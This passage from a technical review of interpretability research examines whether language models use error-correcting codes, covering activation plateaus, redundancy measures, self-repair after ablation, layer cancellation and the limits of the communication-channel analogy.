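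Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may instead be a general robustness that models learn, in which a wide range of nearby activations leads to similar outputs. They correctly point out that, whatever causes the plateaus, candidate features would still be privileged over their mixtures. However, privileged directions need not be features in superposition.

Stable regions could explain this. Suppose a step of size 1 along the "wealth" direction takes an activation into a region for texts about poverty, and a step of size 1 along the "gender" direction takes it into a region for texts about women. If both boundaries are flat and at right angles to these directions, an equal mixture reaches them only at size 1.41. This is the extreme case in the table above, and blurred boundaries would give a lower exponent. A decoder that chooses the nearest codeword also has flat boundaries,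 so this explanation is compatible with some kind of code. But the explanation does not require the network to have more features than dimensions, or the features to interfere with each other.

The researchers also mention the possibility that normal activations lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that later layers move slightly displaced activations back onto it. For example, if the normal activations form a ring, a layer could correct an activation that is slightly too far from the centre, but not one that has moved along the ring, because the new position is just as normal as the old one. This would be a kind of error correction, but without separate codewords.

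The directions that lead away from a curved surface also change from place to place, whereas a feature is supposed to have the same direction everywhere. Comparing q between individual prompts could help distinguish the two explanations. The published exponents can't be used for this because they come from response curves that combine all 30 prompts.

Layers that cancel part of what the previous layer wrote could also contribute. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports this behaviour in five of seven major open model families.

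### Searching for features with the exponent

In preliminary experiments that they have not published in full, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for the directions that maximise the exponent q. The search found directions with a high q that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that a q above 2 seems to be necessary for a direction to be a feature, but is not sufficient.

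A later result makes even the first part of that conclusion less certain. Ferreira da Silva reports that when the test was applied to Qwen3.6-27B, contrastive directions were privileged over their mixtures, but J-lens directions were not. J-lens is a method from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary. The main test used 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words. Only one pair for English words had an overlap below the usual limit of 0.1, so the researchers relaxed the limit to 0.25 for English.

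The researchers had expected a better result because J-lens seems to work well in other respects. The result lowered their confidence in both J-lens and their test. They cannot tell which of the two is wrong without a separate way to identify a language model's true features.

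## Redundant neurons and layers that compensate for damage

A disturbance can also have little effect because other neurons in the same layer, or later layers, carry the information it destroys. Such redundancy is common in trained networks, but it is not by itself an error-correcting code.

### Measuring redundancy with eigenvalues

When neurons rise and fall together, a layer's activations vary mostly along a few directions. Each entry of the layer's covariance matrix measures how strongly a pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along perpendicular directions called principal components.

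In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner sort the eigenvalues by size and fit a power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^α. The faster the eigenvalues fall, the less of its space the layer uses. Marshall and Kirchner call the code redundant when the layer uses only a small part of its space. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, for example, the first six components hold 90% of the variance when α is −2, but it takes about 470 components when α is −1 and about 810 when α is −0.5.

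They applied this to GPT-2 XL and to an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) based on the image classifier ResNet-18. In the autoencoder, α was just below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle and below −1 again at the end. In GPT-2 XL, the only language model they tested, α stayed above −1 throughout, so by this measure the model is not very redundant.

Training the autoencoder with more dropout generally made the eigenvalues fall faster. In later layers, the eigenvalues also began to form a step, with a group of large values followed by a steep drop. Marshall and Kirchner regard this as a characteristic sign of error-correcting codes, but they note that the drop was less sharp than a linear code would produce, and they did not identify the code.

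### Two covariance matrices

The eigenvalues of a layer's covariance matrix cannot show whether the layer has a useful code. Suppose, for example, that a layer has three neurons, each with a variance of 1. If all three always have the same value, every entry of the matrix is 1, and its eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0. If no two neurons are correlated, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and all three eigenvalues are 1.

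*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) combines the eigenvalues into a single number, the spectral redundancy. It is 0 when all D eigenvalues are equal and 1 − 1/D when only one is above zero. The first matrix scores 2/3 and the second scores 0. But very different sets of patterns can produce the same matrix.

| What the neurons represent | Spectral redundancy | Smallest distance |
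|---|---|---|
| One bit, copied three times | 2/3 | 3 |
| One continuous quantity, copied three times | 2/3 | none |
| Three independent bits | 0 | 1 |
| Two bits and a parity check | 0 | 2 |
| Hamming (7,4) codewords, in seven neurons | 0 | 3 |

The first two rows have the same covariance matrix, but only the first is a code that can correct an error. The second row has no gap between allowed patterns, so a later layer can only average the copies. On average, that removes two thirds of the noise's squared length.

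The last row shows the opposite problem, where the eigenvalues give no sign of redundancy although the Hamming code corrects any single error. If all sixteen codewords are equally common, any two of the seven bits are uncorrelated, because each parity check links four bits. Correlation between neurons is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good code.

### Random projections and lost information

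Marshall and Kirchner also examined the shape of the representation by showing the autoencoder a dot moving in a circle and projecting each layer's activations onto three random directions. The projected point moved fairly smoothly in layers whose eigenvalues fell quickly, and jumped about in the others. With more dropout, the projections also explained more of the variation in the input.

A smooth path suggests that similar inputs produce similar activations, which makes a layer easier to interpret, but such a path is nearly the opposite of a set of separate codewords.

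A supplementary experiment comes closer to testing error correction. The researchers trained a very deep network to preserve its input despite dropout in every layer, and estimated how much information about the input remained at each depth. Without redundancy, each layer would lose the same share of what was left, so the information would decay exponentially. At a dropout rate of 20%, for example, 11% would survive ten layers. The information in the trained network did not decay exponentially.

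In this experiment, the noise is known and was present during training, and each layer must pass on the surviving information in a form that can withstand the next loss. But a network could do this by copying its input several times and renewing the copies at each layer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network learned to protect information against dropout, but it doesn't show that the network used anything better than repetition.

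### Keeping a random subset of neurons

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* measures redundancy more directly. The researchers trained new linear classifiers on random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer of 30 image networks. The table shows the share of neurons they could discard and still reach 90% of the accuracy they got with the whole layer.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
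|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16, a transformer | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

Different random subsets of the same size gave similar results, so the useful information is spread over the whole layer. Subsets with more than about 20% of ResNet50's neurons did about as well as the same number of principal components. Apparently, the activations vary in far fewer directions than the layer has neurons, and almost any large enough subset captures most of that variation.

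The redundancy seems to come from spare width. When the researchers trained versions of ResNet50 with smaller final layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed about 90% of them. The protection is also uneven, since dropping neurons reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes.

The decoder in these results was a classifier outside the network. The researchers trained a new one for every subset of neurons, so it could adapt to the missing ones. The network's own next layer would have to use weights it learned with all neurons present. The experiment shows that information about the input exists in many places, but not that the network can use what is left to repair a loss.

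### How similar the layers are

The residual stream makes some redundancy between layers unavoidable, because each layer adds to a vector that already contains the output of earlier layers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar the successive states are in sixteen language models. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model and compared the states after every pair of layers with CKA, a similarity score between 0 and 1. The effective depth of a model with L layers is

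D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where ρ(k) is the average similarity between layers that are k steps apart, and the sum runs from 1 to L − 1. If the states had nothing in common, D would equal L. If they were all the same, D would be 1.

A model can have a low D without wasting most of its layers. Suppose that every layer adds something equally large and unrelated to what the others add. The state after layer 32 then still contains everything in the state after layer 16, and the two have a similarity of 1/2. For a model with L layers, D is 2L/(L + 1), which is only 1.94 for 32 layers.

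Fifteen of the sixteen models were below this reference value, most of them by 20 to 44%. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below it when the researchers scaled all token vectors to the same length. Training is only partly responsible for the low values. OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers but an effective depth of about 1.2, and its architecture has nearly the same effective depth with random weights. Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of about 1.5 when trained and 1.1 with random weights, so the trained model's states are less redundant than the untrained model's.

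Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap below the reference value to correlations between what different layers add. However, CKA ignores sign. If one layer adds a vector and the next subtracts it, their CKA score is the same as if both had added it. Effective depth therefore cannot distinguish spare copies from cancellation, and researchers have to intervene in the model to tell them apart.

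### Removing a layer

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model completes with "baseball". To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with the output it had produced for another prompt, and repeated this with fifteen different prompts.

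They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself contributes to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers changed in ways that made up for part of the loss. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt later layers.

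When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In the middle layers, where it was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Some of this compensation happened without one layer taking over another's work. Late feed-forward layers lower the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after an ablation. The compensation followed the lost contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from feed-forward layers lowering the logit less.

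### Backups, cancellation and decoders

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains why this second mechanism can look like repair. It defines self-repair as a component's direct effect on a logit minus the fall in that logit when the component is removed. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one always subtracts 70% of that. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By this definition, the model has repaired 70% of the damage, although nothing has replaced the missing component.

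A backup that adds 0.7 when the first component is missing would give the same score. The two mechanisms behave differently in the intact model, and a decoder would behave differently from both when the contribution is too large.

| What the later component does | Logit in the intact model | First component removed | First component doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a backup, adding 0.7 when the contribution is missing | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
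| Cancels 70% of the contribution | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Decodes, restoring the correct value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The clearest examples of backup components are in GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) copy the name "Anna" to the output. When researchers disable these heads, called name movers, other heads begin to copy the name.

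*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that these backups are easy to overlook. Eight of the model's 144 heads are known backups for three name movers. When the researchers removed one head at a time from the intact model and ranked the heads by importance, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. When they first removed the name movers and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew, that figure rose to 94%.

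Rushing and Nanda point out that these heads, though spare copies for this task, also copy names in the intact model on other text. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. This arrangement could develop without any pressure to survive damage, because it is a convenient way to share work between layers.

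Other studies find that cancellation accounts for some of the apparent repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that later components already oppose earlier ones in the undamaged model. It proposes a relation between the size of an intervention and the response. In the name-copying task, seven heads followed this relation, and all seven already opposed earlier components before the intervention. Some heads that do not follow the relation could still be backups.

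*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. The researchers then kept the retrieval heads but blocked their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed copying less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The suppressing heads therefore seem to respond directly to the retrieval heads' output, and the backup heads to some less direct signal.

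### Noisy repair and the role of normalisation

The Chinchilla experiments tested whole layers of one model on prompts about facts. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, using ordinary text from the models' training data (a million tokens for Pythia-1B). They found self-repair in many later layers of all these models, but on average it did not fully restore the lost effect.

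The compensation also varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components hardly reacted, and sometimes they overcompensated, so that the correct token's logit was higher without the head than with it. For some heads, the head's direct effect did not predict at all how much the logit would fall after the head was removed.

Some repair happened even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention or feed-forward layer could have caused it. It came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains becomes larger.

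For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head shrinks the divisor by about 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, which counts as 58% repair. But the smaller divisor also enlarges every other logit by 2%, so it changes the temperature of the prediction without restoring any of the lost information.

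Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They consider the figure rough because they had to cap extreme values. They calculated it as a share of the direct effect, though they sometimes describe it as 30% of the repair.

Much of the repair by feed-forward layers came from a few neurons that had been counteracting the head and did so less after its removal. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active in more than 16% of cases, so there is no dedicated repair neuron.

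### What the repair protects against

Ablation results are hard to interpret as evidence of a code, because nobody ablates heads or layers when a model is in normal use. The researchers who discovered backup heads suggested that models learn them because of dropout, but Chinchilla also compensates for ablation and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that training steps sometimes break a component, so training favours networks that can compensate, though they emphasise that this is conjecture. Rushing and Nanda warn that some of the repair may be a side effect of putting the model in a state that no input would produce.

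The redundancy is also very uneven. Llama-7B partly makes up for the loss of a whole attention head, but it stops producing sensible text if a single super weight is removed. None of these studies measures how much spare capacity a given level of protection requires as models grow. A backup head is a copy, so the results so far give no reason to assume that the protection is more efficient than simple repetition.

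### Layers that oppose the previous layer

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* studies cancellation in undamaged models. For each pair of layers, the researchers compared the vectors the two layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1. They averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the average for neighbouring layers was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. Vectors from layers farther apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned.

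If both vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. Most of what the second layer writes is unrelated to the first layer's output, since the opposing part makes up only 4% of the second vector's squared length. But two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016 in either direction, so −0.2 is far from what chance would produce.

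Models learn this behaviour during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and stronger and more widespread later. GPT-2 and Phi models do not show it, which the researchers think may be related to these models' use of dropout. They do have activation plateaus, so opposition between neighbouring layers cannot be the general cause of plateaus.

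The researchers also scaled a layer's contribution before the next layer read it. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, some layers, mainly early ones, wrote in the direction of the missing vector. A layer that only cancelled the contribution would have written nothing in that direction, so the result looks a little more like a decoder that pulls the state towards a correct value. But the researchers note that removing the contribution puts the model in an unnatural state, and that separate self-repair mechanisms could be responsible.

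A decoder should also leave a correct state alone, but this opposition occurs on almost every token of ordinary text. Whether it corrects anything depends on what it removes. The researchers calculated how a layer responds to small changes along the fifty directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. The layer almost completely removed changes along some of these directions and enlarged changes along the rest by about half, so it is selective. But the fifty directions held only a little over 15% of the squared length of the previous layer's contribution, so most of that contribution remains unexamined.

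Their explanation, the propose-and-reject hypothesis, is that one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses the context to remove those that do not fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million", which fits the whole number. Consistent with this, opposition between layers is more frequent for tokens whose meaning depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggers it between 12.4 pairs of layers on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". The number of opposing pairs also rises by about one for every thousand tokens into a text.

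If the hypothesis is right, the wrong candidates are the errors, the context provides the redundancy, and the next layer acts as a decoder. The researchers say they did not test this. A test could keep the same candidates but change the context so that a different candidate becomes correct. A decoder should then keep the new correct candidate and remove the old one, while a layer that only cancels would treat both candidates as it did before.

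## What a code reading changes in interpretability, and where the channel comparison fails

Most interpretability methods read, remove or change one part of a network at a time. These methods can mislead in predictable ways if the network represents features as codewords spread over many neurons and later layers correct small errors in those codewords. But this reasoning treats part of the network as a communication channel, and a trained network doesn't come with specifications as a telephone line does.

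### Reading, removing and steering

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to output "true" whenever both inputs of at least one of eight pairs were on. One hidden neuron responds to four of the pairs. It also responds when inputs 3 and 4 are on, although they belong to different pairs, so someone who examined only this neuron would conclude that it detects an odd mixture of inputs. The network as a whole can still distinguish inputs 3 and 4 from a real pair. Among the neurons that push the output towards "true", inputs 3 and 11, which do form a pair, have positive weights to the same six, while inputs 3 and 4 share only two.

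A neuron that responds to several features is not evidence of a code, though. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions is enough to produce such neurons. Suppose two neurons respond to one feature with the pattern (1, 1) and to another with (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. The two neurons also have no spare capacity for protection against errors, because they already store two feature values.

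Ablating neurons one at a time can make important neurons look useless. If neurons together carry a message in a code with minimum distance five, a decoder that picks the nearest codeword can correct any two errors, so silencing any single neuron does not change the decoded message. Self-repair in language models causes a milder version of this problem.

Darade and Thorat (2026) measured this clearly in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number written in a given base. For 437 in base 10, the digit at position 1 is 3, because positions count from 0 at the last digit. They then stopped the output positions from attending to the token that specifies which digit to report, in some or all layers.

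| Layers in which the output can read the digit position | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All ten | 99.8% |
| Only the first two | 91.0% |
| Only the last eight | 73.1% |
| None | 32.1% |

Blocking the last eight layers lowers performance by 9 percentage points and blocking the first two lowers it by 27, but blocking all ten lowers it by 68. Even added together, the two partial effects understate how much the model relies on this token. The cause is probably simple repetition, since the residual stream keeps the digit position available to later layers.

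Activation plateaus can also make steering results misleading. A researcher who tries only weak steering may wrongly conclude that a direction is irrelevant, while strong steering may move activations into a different region, where the direction has other effects. Measuring the response at many strengths avoids both problems.

The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoders, because their reconstruction of an activation always differs slightly from the original. If these errors were like random disturbances, later layers should mostly suppress them. But Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that in nearly every layer of GPT-2 small, using the reconstruction changed the model's predictions at least twice as much as a random disturbance of the same size. The errors no longer looked unusually harmful when Lee and Heimersheim compared them with random directions that follow the covariance of real activations.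 The size of a reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to its effect, because its direction matters too.

If later layers do correct small errors, an autoencoder could also miss a weak feature without visibly changing the output, so unchanged output does not prove that it has found all the features. Other common tests are not much stricter. Shi and colleagues cite a study of autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several of the tests.

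### Reading codes from the weights

Most methods for finding features use a network's activations. Adler and colleagues instead use its weights, mainly their signs. They sort the hidden neurons by whether they raise or lower the output. Among those that raise it, they look for groups of inputs with positive weights to the same neurons. The neurons shared by a group form the code for the feature that combines its inputs.

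In the network with eight pairs, the code for inputs 3 and 11 consists of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, each of which computes an approximate AND of the two inputs. The code for inputs 9 and 13 is neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, and the code for inputs 5 and 12 is neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. Written as 16-bit strings, any two of these codes differ in at least five positions. A decoder that chose the nearest codeword could identify a single active pair even if two neurons were wrongly switched on or off.

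The network has no such decoder. Its output neuron adds up the evidence to determine whether any pair is complete, and doesn't need to identify which one. Overlaps between codes matter because inputs from different pairs can activate the shared neurons and make the network wrongly output "true". Some of the neurons that lower the output counteract this by responding when only one input of a pair is on.

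The network has 16 neurons for eight pairs, so it could have used a separate neuron for each pair. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than solutions without overlaps. If so, the codes would appear even if they gave no protection against errors.

In the researchers' most direct test, the network had to detect four consecutive 1s in a row of 128 inputs. Each training example was labeled only by whether it contained such a run. After training on 10,000 examples, the network was right on 99% of new ones. Each possible run had a code of about 13 neurons on average. The researchers could read these codes from the weights because each neuron in a code had four consecutive positive weights.

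They then wrote a decoder that looks only at the hidden neurons that raise the output, and reports a run if every neuron in that run's code is active enough. They tested it on 50 trained networks, with 2,000 inputs each. For 82.63% of inputs, the decoder reported exactly the runs that were present, or none if there were none.

| Is there a run of four 1s? | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own answer | 0.71% | 1.65% |
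| The decoder based on the codes | 6.82% | 7.66% |

The codes account for most of what the network does, but the network makes far fewer mistakes than the decoder. One likely reason is that the decoder ignores all the neurons that lower the output.

The result also provides little evidence about error correction. The decoder requires every neuron in a code to be active enough, so silencing one neuron would make it miss a run. Adler and colleagues argue that spreading a signal over several neurons makes it tolerant of noise, but they report no experiment that adds noise or silences neurons.

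Their analysis of the network's limits is more informative, because it correctly predicts a number. They trained networks with 32 inputs on formulas made of clauses, each of which is true if four particular inputs are all on. About half of the hidden neurons raise the output, and about half of the weights to those neurons are positive. With h hidden neurons, that makes about 8h positive weights. A neuron needs four of them to belong to a clause's code, so if there are k clauses, each can have a code of about

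8h / (4k) = 2h/k neurons.

For 32 neurons and 32 clauses, the formula gives an average of 2 neurons per clause, and the trained networks had almost exactly that. At all three hidden-layer sizes, errors began to build up when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2. The networks seemed to have no alternative method.

In coding terms, redundancy shrinks as the number of features grows. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each code used about 14 neurons, but the networks began to fail when there were about as many features as neurons. These experiments therefore show overlapping codes without superposition.

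The method takes little compute because it needs no extra network, but it depends on knowing what the inputs mean. In most of the experiments, the researchers also used the known formula to decide which weights to compare. For formulas made of pairs, they did this without the formula by matching each input to the one whose weights had the most similar sizes. This recovered almost the whole formula if the network had enough training data.

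If an embedding mixes the inputs before they reach the neurons, the weight matrix looks random. In small examples, multiplying it by the embedding matrix made the codes visible again. This doesn't work directly for later layers because a nonlinear function comes in between. Adler and colleagues outline a layer-by-layer procedure for such networks but leave its central step unsolved. So far they have applied the method only to small networks and mostly to logical formulas.

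### Building a known code into a transformer

Mack and colleagues build a code into the model instead of searching for an unknown one. They insert a parity bottleneck before every feed-forward layer. The bottleneck replaces the layer's input with a combination of a few feature directions from a fixed list.

A formula generates each feature's direction from the feature's number, written in binary. The sign of each coordinate depends on whether certain bits of that number contain an even or odd number of 1s. For a feature numbered 1011, a coordinate that uses the first and last bits has a plus sign because those bits contain two 1s, while one that uses the two middle bits has a minus sign because they contain only one. The classical code that keeps the directions nearly at right angles determines which bits each coordinate uses.

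In the main models, the bottleneck works in three steps:

1. It picks the 16 coordinates of the input with the largest absolute values. These coordinates count as features themselves.
2. It scores only those formula-generated features that a fixed scheme links to the chosen coordinates, and keeps the best 32.
3. It adds up the 48 selected directions, each multiplied by its score, and passes the result to the feed-forward layer.

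Each bottleneck selects from about 33,000 features. The model computes their directions as needed, so it doesn't have to store them. Using learned directions instead would have increased the largest model from 1.3 to 4.5 billion parameters.

The built-in code still makes training much slower. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took 22% longer, so training took about eight times as long. Mack and colleagues estimate 8 to 14 times at this scale.

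In return, an analyst knows which features each feed-forward layer receives. In three standard tests, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to these features than to features from sparse autoencoders trained on an ordinary model. But these features were harder to describe in words. Their descriptions scored 0.80 on a measure of how well they predict when a feature is active, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two types of autoencoder.

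Steering is the closest thing to a test of error correction. The parity model's best concept score under steering was about 0.23 out of 2, compared with about 0.18 for the ordinary model, and its text lost fluency more slowly as the steering got stronger. The researchers attribute this to later bottlenecks removing the parts of the disturbance that don't match a selected feature, but they did not measure the disturbance before and after a bottleneck. They also steered the parity model at many layers and the ordinary model at only one, because each worked best that way.

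Even if the explanation is right, the correction is limited. The bottleneck filters only what the feed-forward layer reads, so a disturbance in the residual stream can still reach later attention layers. The bottleneck also cannot correct a feature's strength, which can take any value. Since it always keeps 48 features, a large enough disturbance could displace a real one.

### The analyst chooses the channel

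An engineer designing a code for a telephone line knows the sender, the receiver, the possible messages and the noise on the line. An analyst studying a trained network has to choose all four. The sender could be the prompt, the previous layer or a single attention head. The receiver could be the next layer, the final output or a classifier the analyst has trained.

A two-neuron example shows how much depends on the assumed noise. The neurons represent a number x as the pair (x, −x), and a later layer recovers x by taking half the difference between them. If x is 0.7, the pair is (0.7, −0.7). The table shows three ways a disturbance of 0.2 could affect the pair.

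| Assumed noise | Disturbed pair | Half the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount to both neurons | (0.9, −0.5) | 0.7 | The layer corrects the error completely |
| Affects only one neuron | (0.9, −0.7) | 0.8 | A decoder can detect the error but not correct it |
| Pushes the neurons in opposite directions | (0.9, −0.9) | 0.9 | No decoder can detect the error |

In the second row, the two values no longer cancel out, so there must have been a disturbance. But the original number could have been 0.7 with a disturbance in the first neuron, or 0.9 with one in the second. In the third row, the disturbed pair is exactly what the network would produce for 0.9. So the same representation corrects errors, only detects them, or does neither, depending on the noise.

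The result also depends on which messages are possible and what the receiver reads. If the only possible messages are −1 and 1, rounding corrects a disturbance of 0.2 in all three cases. If the receiver reads only the first neuron, it gets 0.9 instead of 0.7 in all three.

Real models behave like the first row for one kind of disturbance. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the residual stream vector's entries before each layer reads it. An analyst who added the same amount to every entry would therefore find perfect error correction, but only because the designers included that subtraction.

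Theoretical results about superposition depend on similar choices. Shi and colleagues note that bounds on how many features a layer can hold often seem to contradict each other because they assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors. For example, if a single linear decoder must handle every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of active features. If the decoder searches for the sparsest explanation, the width can grow in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 active features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear decoder needs about 10,000 dimensions and the sparse one about 100.

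The channel comparison works best when an experiment fixes the noise in advance, as McCourt and colleagues did by simulating faults in language models. Even in that case, nobody has specified what the messages are.

### Why it is hard to count the bits

Information theory measures how much a channel transmits by mutual information, the number of bits by which the received signal reduces uncertainty about the message. This measure is nearly useless in an ordinary network without noise.

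Suppose a neuron receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs x/1000. A perfect reader could recover x to any number of decimal places, so the mutual information between input and output is infinite. The same is true for every continuous one-to-one function. With a finite set of inputs, the mutual information is finite, but it still doesn't depend on how far apart the distinct outputs are. If a test uses 1,024 equally likely texts and each produces a different activation, the mutual information is exactly 10 bits, even if some of the activations differ by only a billionth.

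Researchers have therefore often divided each neuron's range into bins and counted how often activations fall into each. The resulting estimate of information depends on the width of the bins. The outputs of the neuron above fill ten bins of width 0.0001, which gives an estimate of 3.3 bits, but they all fall into one bin of width 0.001, which gives an estimate of zero. Multiplying the neuron's output by ten and dividing the next weight by ten doesn't change what the network computes, but with the narrower bins it raises the estimate from 3.3 to 6.6 bits.

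This problem mattered in a debate about the information bottleneck, a theory that describes learning as keeping only the information about an input that helps predict the answer. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks gain information about their inputs early in training and lose some of it later. Saxe and colleagues replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) that this later loss of information depended on the activation function. It appeared with functions that level off at both ends, which put many activations in the same outer bins, but generally not with ReLUs.

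Goldfeld and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that, for many common activation functions, the true mutual information in a network without noise is either infinite or constant, so it can't fall during training. They argued that the binned estimates instead reflect how closely the activations cluster. They added random noise to the neurons' outputs to get a meaningful quantity.

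Tight, well-separated clusters could serve as codewords, but the number of bits still depends on the bins or the added noise. Marshall and Kirchner avoided this problem in their experiment on very deep networks because dropout supplied the noise.

### Decodable information that the output does not read

Even with a good measure of information, the channel comparison has another problem. A network can contain information that no later step reads, whereas a telephone line has a receiver whose purpose is to read the messages.

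The digit task of Darade and Thorat shows this well because it has an obvious step-by-step solution. For a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 437, base 10 and position 1, dividing by 10 gives 43.7, rounding down gives 43, and the remainder after division by 10 is 3.

The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from the activations. At the token that holds the digit position, the probes predicted both the quotient and the rounded quotient with an R² of 0.96. A linear formula that used N, B and D directly reached only 0.50. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the model computes the quotient at this token and sends it to the output.

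To test this, they ran the model on one problem but let the output positions read the digit-position token from another. They changed only this connection, in every layer. If the connection carried the quotient, the answer should change when the second problem has a different number. For example, with 582 instead of 437, the rounded quotient would be 58 and the digit would be 8.

| What differs in the second problem | Answer stays the same | Answer changes to that of the second problem |
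|---|---|---|
| The number N | 100% | 0% |
| The base B | 100% | 0% |
| The digit position D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output therefore uses this token only to determine which digit to report. The quotient is also present at this token, but the output does not read it from there. When the researchers removed about four-fifths of the attention connections, the models still got 93.4% of the answers right. In these reduced models, the number, the base and the position reached the output along mostly separate routes.

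Some of the decodable information did not come from learning. The probes could predict some quantities nearly as well before training, when the weights were random, as they could afterwards. This fits the theorem of Hänni and colleagues that random layers make many logical combinations readable.

Darade and Thorat do not rule out that the model computes the quotient. They did not work out how the output positions produce the answer, and something similar to the formula could happen there. Their result concerns one connection in small models trained on one task, but it shows that a probe can be accurate without identifying a message that one part of the network sends to another.

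A probe is also a decoder the analyst supplies, like the classifiers trained on random subsets of neurons. Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features. The strongest claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour, as in the codeword swap test in the 50-neuron network.

### The debate about neural codes

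Neuroscientists have argued about similar problems for longer. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), Romain Brette argues that the idea of a neural code is often misleading. He has three main objections:

- A code that researchers find in an experiment depends on details that the neurons' activity does not convey. For example, a light-sensitive cell may respond to both colour and brightness. If an experiment varies only the colour, the cell seems to encode colour, but outside the laboratory its activity could mean either.
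- A code has meaning only for someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. The experimenter knows this, but the brain has to build its knowledge of the world from relations between its signals and its actions.
- Neurons act on one another continuously and in loops, whereas the coding metaphor describes a chain that runs from stimulus to code to reader.

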